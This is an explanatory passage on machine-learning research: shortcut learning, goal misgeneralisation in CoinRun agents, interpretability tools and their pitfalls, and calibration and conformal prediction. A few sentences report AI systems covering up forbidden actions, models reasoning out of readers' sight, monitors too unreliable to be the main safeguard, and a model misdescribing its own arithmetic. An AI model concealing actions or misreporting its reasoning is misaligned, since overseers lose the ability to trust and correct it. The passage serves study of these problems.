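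Comparing models trained with different seeds does not reveal a shortcut that all of them learn. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Ink helps predict cancer in such images, so any model that ignores it will get a lower held-out score, and retraining with new seeds will keep producing models that use it. When a problem is underspecified, by contrast, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, so people can use tests on unusual cases to choose among the models without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

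### Agents that ran past the coin

A model that chooses actions can also learn an unintended pattern. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent received a reward only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

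Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if its designers had rewarded something else. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level. They argue that such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm while pursuing a wrong goal.

Interpreting a score on the changed levels requires knowing how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. This was only slightly more often than a simple program that just moved right and jumped at random, which got it in 55.50%. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

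Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. How much variety in training an agent needs depends on the task, though. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

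Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity by asking a person. Their method produced two candidate goals using 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there. A person looked at a typical picture for each goal and chose the coin, which supplied the one piece of information missing from the training data. After further training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, which makes the result harder for others to check.

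Sometimes it isn't clear which pattern is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and both goals would have earned the same rewards in training.

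### Predicting orbits without learning the force

Planets are a good subject for such tests because we know the law we want a model to learn. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its path. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the planet and the sun, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law applies to many problems besides orbits.

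In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the gravitational force. A *foundation model* is a model trained on one broad task, such as predicting the next word, that people then adapt to other tasks. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

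On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They next fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One formula, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not include distance.

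A search applied to poor predictions will always return some formula, and a different sample can produce a different one, so these formulas are not laws stored in the model. The comparison with an "oracle" is better evidence. The oracle is a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, along with the same examples of forces. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so there were enough examples to learn from.

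The oracle had an advantage because a planet's path does not reveal its mass, on which the force depends. A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's paths. The search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ, although in this one the force does weaken with distance.

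### The inductive bias probe

A model's failure to predict forces might be specific to forces, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a model extrapolates from a few examples of each of many new tasks. In one of their simpler cases, a walker starts on square 1 of a row of five squares and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. A model first learns to predict the next step from many sequences of these moves.

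1. The researchers decide what the model should have learned, called the *state*. Here it is the walker's current square. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both lead to square 2, so they have the same state.
2. They give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences according to the square where each one ends.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples and record its predictions for other sequences.
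4. They repeat this with new random labels, each time starting from a fresh copy, until they have 100 copies.
5. They check whether sequences that end on the same square get the same prediction, and whether sequences that end on different squares often get different ones.

Both checks in the last step are needed, because a model that predicts 1 for everything passes the first and fails the second. Scores range from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. The transformer never chose an illegal next step in the walking task, yet it scored only 0.48 on the first check and 0.68 on the second. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

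For the orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, and the labels are random linear functions of that state. The researchers compared the model with an oracle that received the state directly. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They also tested models of the board game Othello, whose preferred moves were legal more than 99% of the time. These models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Information about which moves are allowed is enough to choose a legal move, but not to answer other questions about the board.

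Still, the Othello models had learned something useful. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour held more squares, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without training on games. A weak score on the probe therefore means that a model does not reliably use the board to extrapolate from a few examples, though it may still have learned something about the board. The probe can test only for a state that somebody has specified in advance.

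### Design choices that lead to Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer had failed to learn the force and found that three design choices mattered. The first was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model began training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from examples. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

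With ordinary numbers, small errors built up because each predicted position became an input for the next prediction. After a few dozen steps, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random errors to the past positions during training. At the best settings, these models predicted orbits more accurately than the models that used bins, but they still did not learn the force precisely.

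What made the difference was how many past positions a model could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

where the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions and the force are therefore enough to find the next position. Many different ellipses around the sun pass through any two points, so a model that sees only two positions can't simply fit an ellipse and continue it. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from the numbers inside each model, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

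| Past positions the model sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A transformer can learn either Newton's pattern or Kepler's, depending on its design. This is consistent with the result of Vafa and colleagues, who tested one design and found that it predicted accurately without learning the force law. Liu and colleagues did not run that probe on their two-position model, so their result does not show that the model would pass it. Their task was also easier, because every simulated sun had the same mass and the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, but a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know how many to choose.

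### Worlds with altered laws

Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models, so a correct answer about gravity may be memorized. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem in a test of three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the path of a planet with ten numbers attached, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining numbers. Most of the predictions were poor. The test used only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about those models and weaker evidence about newer ones.

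Researchers can also change the laws of physics in a simulation, so that memory and observation lead to different answers. *MaD Physics* (2026) describes simulated worlds in which gravity falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r², or in which an object is harder to push in one direction than in another. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gives an example in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world with 1/r gravity and a steady pull to the north. The agent found the 1/r law but missed the pull, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10. It justified the 1/r law with a standard argument about gravity in two dimensions, which a physics student could know before doing any experiment. The northward pull was the better test of whether the agent could learn from observation, because it could not have learned about the pull from a textbook.

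### When the wrong pattern matters

The orbit models given 100 positions predicted long paths more accurately than those given two, because an error in one position has less effect on a curve fitted to many. Kepler's pattern is the better one to learn for predicting planets on undisturbed ellipses, but it would fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine mid-orbit. Liu and colleagues expect a model that has learned the force to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this.

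How much a shortcut matters depends on where people will use the model. If one cow photograph in a hundred shows a beach, a model that relies on grass misses about 1% of the cows. That is a minor nuisance in an app that sorts holiday pictures. In a car, the same model could miss a cow standing on the road, where detecting it matters most.

A shortcut can also hold everywhere and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube as treatment. A model that relies on the tube could score well in every hospital. But it would recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it might miss a new patient in the emergency department who doesn't have a tube yet.

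## Evidence from inside the model

Tests for shortcuts mostly compare patterns that somebody has already thought of, but looking inside a model might reveal one that nobody suspected. An engineer can list every parameter of a trained network and record every number it computes on the way to an answer. But a large model has billions of parameters, and none is labeled with what it does. *Interpretability* research tries to turn these numbers into something a person can read and check. The simplest tools show which parts of an input influenced the answer. Others show what information the numbers inside the network carry. The most ambitious work reconstructs the computation step by step, then changes a step to see whether the answer changes as expected.

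### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each pixel of a picture according to its influence on the model's answer, and there are several ways to measure influence. Suppose a model's score for "horse" is 3x₁ + x₂, and the two pixels have the values 1 and 4. A slight increase in the first pixel raises the score three times as much as the same increase in the second, so a *gradient* map highlights the first. But the first pixel contributes 3 to the score of 7 and the second contributes 4, so a map of contributions highlights the second. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* calculates contributions through a whole network. It divides the final score among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units in the next layer down, until every pixel has a share and the pixels' shares add up to the score.

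In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used this method on two models that recognised horses very well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The other was an older type of classifier, and for some pictures its heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these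 photographs had not noticed the tags for many years.

A heatmap can reveal a shortcut only if somebody looks at the right one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts a model's heatmaps into groups of similar ones. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags on upright pictures; and tags on wide ones. The program also helped the researchers find a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so they had padded the edges of the others. It recognised aeroplanes partly by this padding, which was mostly plain blue. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this.

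A heatmap can also look convincing when it has little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the heatmaps again. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps even after everything the network had learned was gone. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". The maps from plain gradients and another method, GradCAM, did change, so those methods passed the test. With some other methods, the bird remained visible, but the new maps differed from the originals in which pixels counted for the answer and which against it.

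The results of this test depend partly on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and an outline may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted that object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different.

Heatmaps are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. The result of adding the tag to the Ferrari is strong evidence of a shortcut, whether or not one trusts the heatmap that led the researchers to try it. A heatmap also shows only where the influential pixels are, so if they cover a horse, the model may be using its shape, colour or coat texture.

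### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers inside a larger one. Liu and colleagues used probing to read the gravitational force from their orbit models. An engineer can look for the tone of film reviews by running a language model on a few hundred of them, recording the numbers in one layer, and training a probe to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If the probe does well on reviews it was not trained on, that layer carries information about tone.

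A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, or even that the model learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe did better than chance at identifying the tone of reviews from a version of the language model BERT whose parameters were all random. Random parameters scramble the words of a review but preserve some differences between reviews, which a probe can use.

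The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots that some were likely to match by chance. Statisticians can correct for the number of tests, but that doesn't solve the problem with probes, because the numbers in a random network really carry information.

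A better control is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network and 75% on the random one, training can account for only five percentage points of the probe's accuracy. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by removing it from the layer and checking whether the network's answers change.

A similar problem affects *sparse autoencoders*. A single unit in a network often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activity as a larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Another program then describes each feature and scores how well the description fits. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that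 in many settings these scores were similar for trained and random language models. A high score therefore does not show that the model learned the feature.

### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest success in reconstructing a whole computation involved a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

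The model learned to treat each number as a rotation, as if on a dial whose pointer moves 14/113 of a full turn with each step of 1. Fifty steps make 700/113 turns, which is six full turns and another 22/113, so the pointer stops at about 70°. Eighty steps leave it at about 328°. The two rotations add up to about 398°, which is the same position as 38°, and 17 steps also end there.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

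cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B.

Here that is 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38°.

One dial is not enough, because some answers are hard to distinguish. On this one, 17 steps and 25 steps end only 3° apart. The network uses five dials, which turn by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full circle per step. For each possible answer, it compares the answer's angle with the sum's angle on every dial and adds up the cosines of the differences, so a perfect match on a dial adds 1 to the total.

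| Dial | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35/113 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41/113 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42/113 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52/113 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| **Total** | **5.00** | **−1.97** | **1.40** |

The table counts the dials equally, but the network weights some more heavily than others. Either way, only the right answer matches on all five dials.

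Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five dials from its output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else from the output reduced the loss by 70%, so the other parts had been slightly hurting performance. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the main layer with the formulas the account predicts, and the network's accuracy did not change.

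The network memorised its training sums early on, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could measure how much it relied on the five dials. They found that the rotation method had been developing since about pass 1,400, which was not visible in the held-out scores. The jump came when the network discarded what it had memorised.

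The account is approximate. The other 79 units fit the formulas less well, and the five dials explain 95% of the variation in the network's final scores. The analysis also took a great deal of manual effort, even though a computer can test this network on every possible input in moments. Other networks may need a separate analysis even for the same task, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms.

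A network may also look incomprehensible because researchers are using the wrong tool. Networks that learn to multiply on such a clock seemed to use every possible dial at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the pattern becomes simple once the numbers are reordered, because the network turns multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5.

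### From an explanation to a proof

People who understand how a network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the list 10, 20, 30, 31, the number 31 gets about 77% of the weight and 30 gets nearly all the rest, so the answer is 31.

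Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network averages the numbers it copies. If the network is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, with at most three different numbers in each, it must be right about the original list too. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with the simple description above and allow for the largest error this could cause.

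| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the description of the weights | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the most parts | 2 million | about 30% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last guarantee is weak but still informative, since always answering "63" would be right for only 6% of lists. The guarantees were better for networks that fitted the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to test an explanation, however people arrived at it.

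The guarantees get weaker because the description leaves out many small, irregular effects. Suppose a hundred such effects each add or subtract 1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 10 or less. But a proof that doesn't use any information about how they combine has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to matter in larger networks too. Their task also had an exact specification, unlike recognising cats.

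### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first built a *replacement model*, which imitates the original using 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For a given question, they graphed the features that influenced the answer and how those features affected each other. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to test the graph's predictions.

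"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it studied adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". The other finds the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, as taught in school. They found no sign of this method in the graph. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain from texts in which people describe how they add, and those descriptions needn't match what happens inside the model. A model's account of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence of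 how it did so.

The memorised table is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the publication year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the features affect the answer and that the model uses them for more than arithmetic questions.

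A written adder works from right to left. In each column it adds two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest. A column adds up to at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. After each column, the digits written so far and the carry equal the sum of the columns already handled. This is a loop invariant, like the one for binary search, and it proves the method correct for numbers of any length.

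The traced method gives no such guarantee. In its simplest form, it picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate. If the last digit is 5, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. The method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, but nobody has proved that it always is. People can test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but not every text in which the model might need to add.

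*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* gives some independent support for the two calculations. It reports that in the language models it examined, some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others mainly work out properties such as whether it is even or odd. A network trained only to add can be easier to understand. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out how a small transformer adds six-digit numbers, copied its parameters into a larger one, and trained the larger one mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

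Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even these graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model also copies some steps from the original model without explaining them, including the step that selects which earlier words to use.

### Several explanations for one answer

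Changing a network and watching the result gives better evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead. Suppose a spam filter has two parts, each of which can recognise a certain scam alone. A researcher who disables one part at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters. A second researcher may disable everything except the first part, and a third everything except the second, and both will find that the filter still catches the scam. Each researcher's explanation passes a test but misses the fact that either part is enough.

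*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this problem, *overdetermination*, as common in neural networks, and recommends more targeted interventions. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that using different but equivalent examples to find a circuit can produce a substantially different one. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, or how closely its behaviour matches that of the whole network. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a worse circuit can score higher on faithfulness than a better one.

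*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that researchers often test many possible circuits and adjust their hypotheses as they go, which makes ordinary estimates unreliable. An engineer has the same problem if she picks the highest-scoring of 100 spam filters and judges it by that same score, which may be partly luck. One precaution is to settle the explanation before seeing the test results. Lindsey and colleagues did this by naming and grouping their features before measuring the effect of changing them.

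### Why Anthropic's team changed its aims

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely. In December 2026 the team announced that it now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss a problem. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to learn why.

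The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

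Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that researchers in the field had misread their own early evidence. One famous unit in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the unit responded to a V shape that both share. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can understand most units directly, even in the largest models.

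*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports sharp disagreement. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Even if Cammarata is right about individual units, knowing what each one responds to is not enough to explain a model. Even in a single-layer network, Nanda and colleagues also had to work out how hundreds of units combined to add two numbers.

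## How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, but many models give a probability with each one, such as a 90% chance that a message is spam. If these probabilities are accurate, people can act on the confident answers and check the rest. Anyone with labelled examples can test the probabilities without looking inside the model.

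### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not yet learned, and more data can reduce it. For example, a spam filter's predictions are uncertain in this way when they depend on a word it has seen only once. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even with more examples of the same kind, because the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. For example, the rings on an abalone's shell don't determine its sex.

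Which kind of uncertainty applies depends partly on what people measure. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) gives the example of a coin toss. If nobody measures how the coin is thrown, the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads, and data from a million more throws won't improve it. If somebody does measure the throw, those measurements and the laws of physics determine how the coin will land. The uncertainty is then epistemic, because the model still has to learn the physics from data.

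The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. Suppose a model checks photos of factory parts for impurities, and dust looks the same as an impurity from the camera's angle. More labelled pictures from that angle won't help, but a worker can turn the part and look again. If the model fails because it has rarely seen a certain impurity, more pictures of that impurity should help.

A model that gives a probability of 50% may have seen thousands of similar cases that split evenly, or it may have seen none, and the probability alone doesn't show which. Comparing several trained models, as in the search for shortcuts, can help. They should all give about 50% if they were trained on many such cases, but may disagree widely if they were trained on none.

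A single best guess leaves out even more information. Henning describes a road that splits in two, where half the drivers in the middle lane steer left and half steer right. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average steering angle, which would steer the car straight at the divider.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, an engineer groups held-out answers by confidence and counts the right ones in each group. The results for 1,000 answers might look like this:

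| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% | 1 point |
| 80% | 300 | 219 | 73% | 7 points |
| 95% | 500 | 410 | 82% | 13 points |

This model is overconfident, especially when its confidence is high. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the measured share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is (200 × 1 + 300 × 7 + 500 × 13)/1,000, or 8.8 percentage points. Each group needs plenty of answers. With only 20 in a group, the measured share would typically be off by about nine points by chance, even if the model's 80% was exactly right. With enough data, the engineer can use the table to correct the model's stated confidence, for example by reporting 82% whenever it gives 95%.

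A model can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a model gives every patient a 30% chance of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. A second model that gives a quarter of the patients a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance is far more useful, if it is also calibrated. One can tell the two apart by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), which gives 0.21 for the first model and 0.09 for the second.

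Pretraining tends to make language models calibrated because its logarithmic loss is lowest when the stated probabilities match how often the continuations occur. If a model gives 90% to continuations that occur only 70% of the time, its average loss on them is about 0.76 (using natural logarithms), and lowering the probability to 70% would reduce the loss to 0.61. Post-training often rewards something else, such as answers that people like. Kalai and colleagues reproduce 2023 measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities for the options were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes language models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right.

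Even a well-calibrated model can become badly calibrated after a distribution shift. The particle classifier described earlier gave a probability of 90% where the correct figure was 8%, because the particle was much rarer in real data than in training. If only the proportions have changed and the engineer knows the new ones, she can recalculate the probabilities. A model is harder to correct when the new data includes a kind of case that was absent from its training. Hurricane Lee became a Category 5 storm, but none of the forecasts from the weather models trained without strong tropical storms predicted this. Anyone who treated the share of forecasts predicting an outcome as its probability would have put the chance of a Category 5 storm at zero.

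### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, works with any model. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and a doctor wants a range that will contain the actual drop 90% of the time.

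1. The engineer trains the model on some patients and sets aside 99 others whose results she knows.
2. For each of the 99, she calculates a score, the size of the difference between the predicted fall and the actual one.
3. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 6 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, she outputs every value that would score 6 or less. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the range is 6 to 18 mmHg.

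The proof works by ranking the new patient's score together with the other 99. If the new patient is like the others, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is within the cut-off if it takes one of the first 90, which has a 90% chance. Ties can only raise that chance. The method needs the 90th score out of 99 because the new patient counts as one of the hundred. With only eight patients set aside, it would need the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the range would have to be infinite.

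The same method works for labels. The score can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right label. If the cut-off is 0.7, the output includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns a picture probabilities of 55% for cat, 35% for fox and 10% for dog, the output is "cat or fox".

The ranges contain the right answer at least 90% of the time even if the model is bad or poorly calibrated, though a bad model's ranges will be wide. This guarantee requires the 99 patients and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than the i.i.d. assumption: names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what is left. If the hospital has since begun to admit sicker patients, the new patient is not exchangeable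 with the old ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 patients the engineer might have drawn. For the set she has, the share of new patients whose range contains the true value will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. If the ranges are right for 95% of the patients in one group, which makes up nine tenths of the total, and for only 45% of everyone else, the overall share is

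0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a doctor's predicted ranges contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but never for anyone under 25. Calibration can hide the same problem, because a model's stated confidence of 80% may be right on average but too high for children and too low for adults.

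### Why there is no guarantee for each patient

Ideally, the range would have a 90% chance of being right for each patient, given details such as that patient's age, weight and symptoms. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If the inputs are exact measurements, the new patient's combination has almost certainly never occurred before. Similar patients may have responded well to the drug, but their records cannot rule out a completely different response to it in a patient with this exact combination. A method that guarantees 90% in every possible situation has to allow for this, so its ranges must be infinitely wide on average.

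A weaker requirement is that the ranges be right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients meet it, because even if the 0.5% of patients with wrong ranges all belong to one such group, they are at most 5% of that group. These ranges may be far too wide to be useful, but Barber and colleagues prove that no other method can do substantially better while covering every possible group.

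Coverage is easier to guarantee for groups chosen in advance. In the simplest case, the engineer sets aside 99 patients under 25 and uses them to calculate a separate cut-off for that age group. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to larger collections of overlapping groups, such as all sets of patients with similar measurements. More flexible collections, meaning those with a higher VC dimension, may require wider ranges. Other researchers assume that patients with similar measurements respond similarly, which lets them get close to the right coverage for each patient as the data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes many recent attempts to go beyond the average guarantee, and further proofs that some weaker targets also cannot be achieved.

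### Why language models guess

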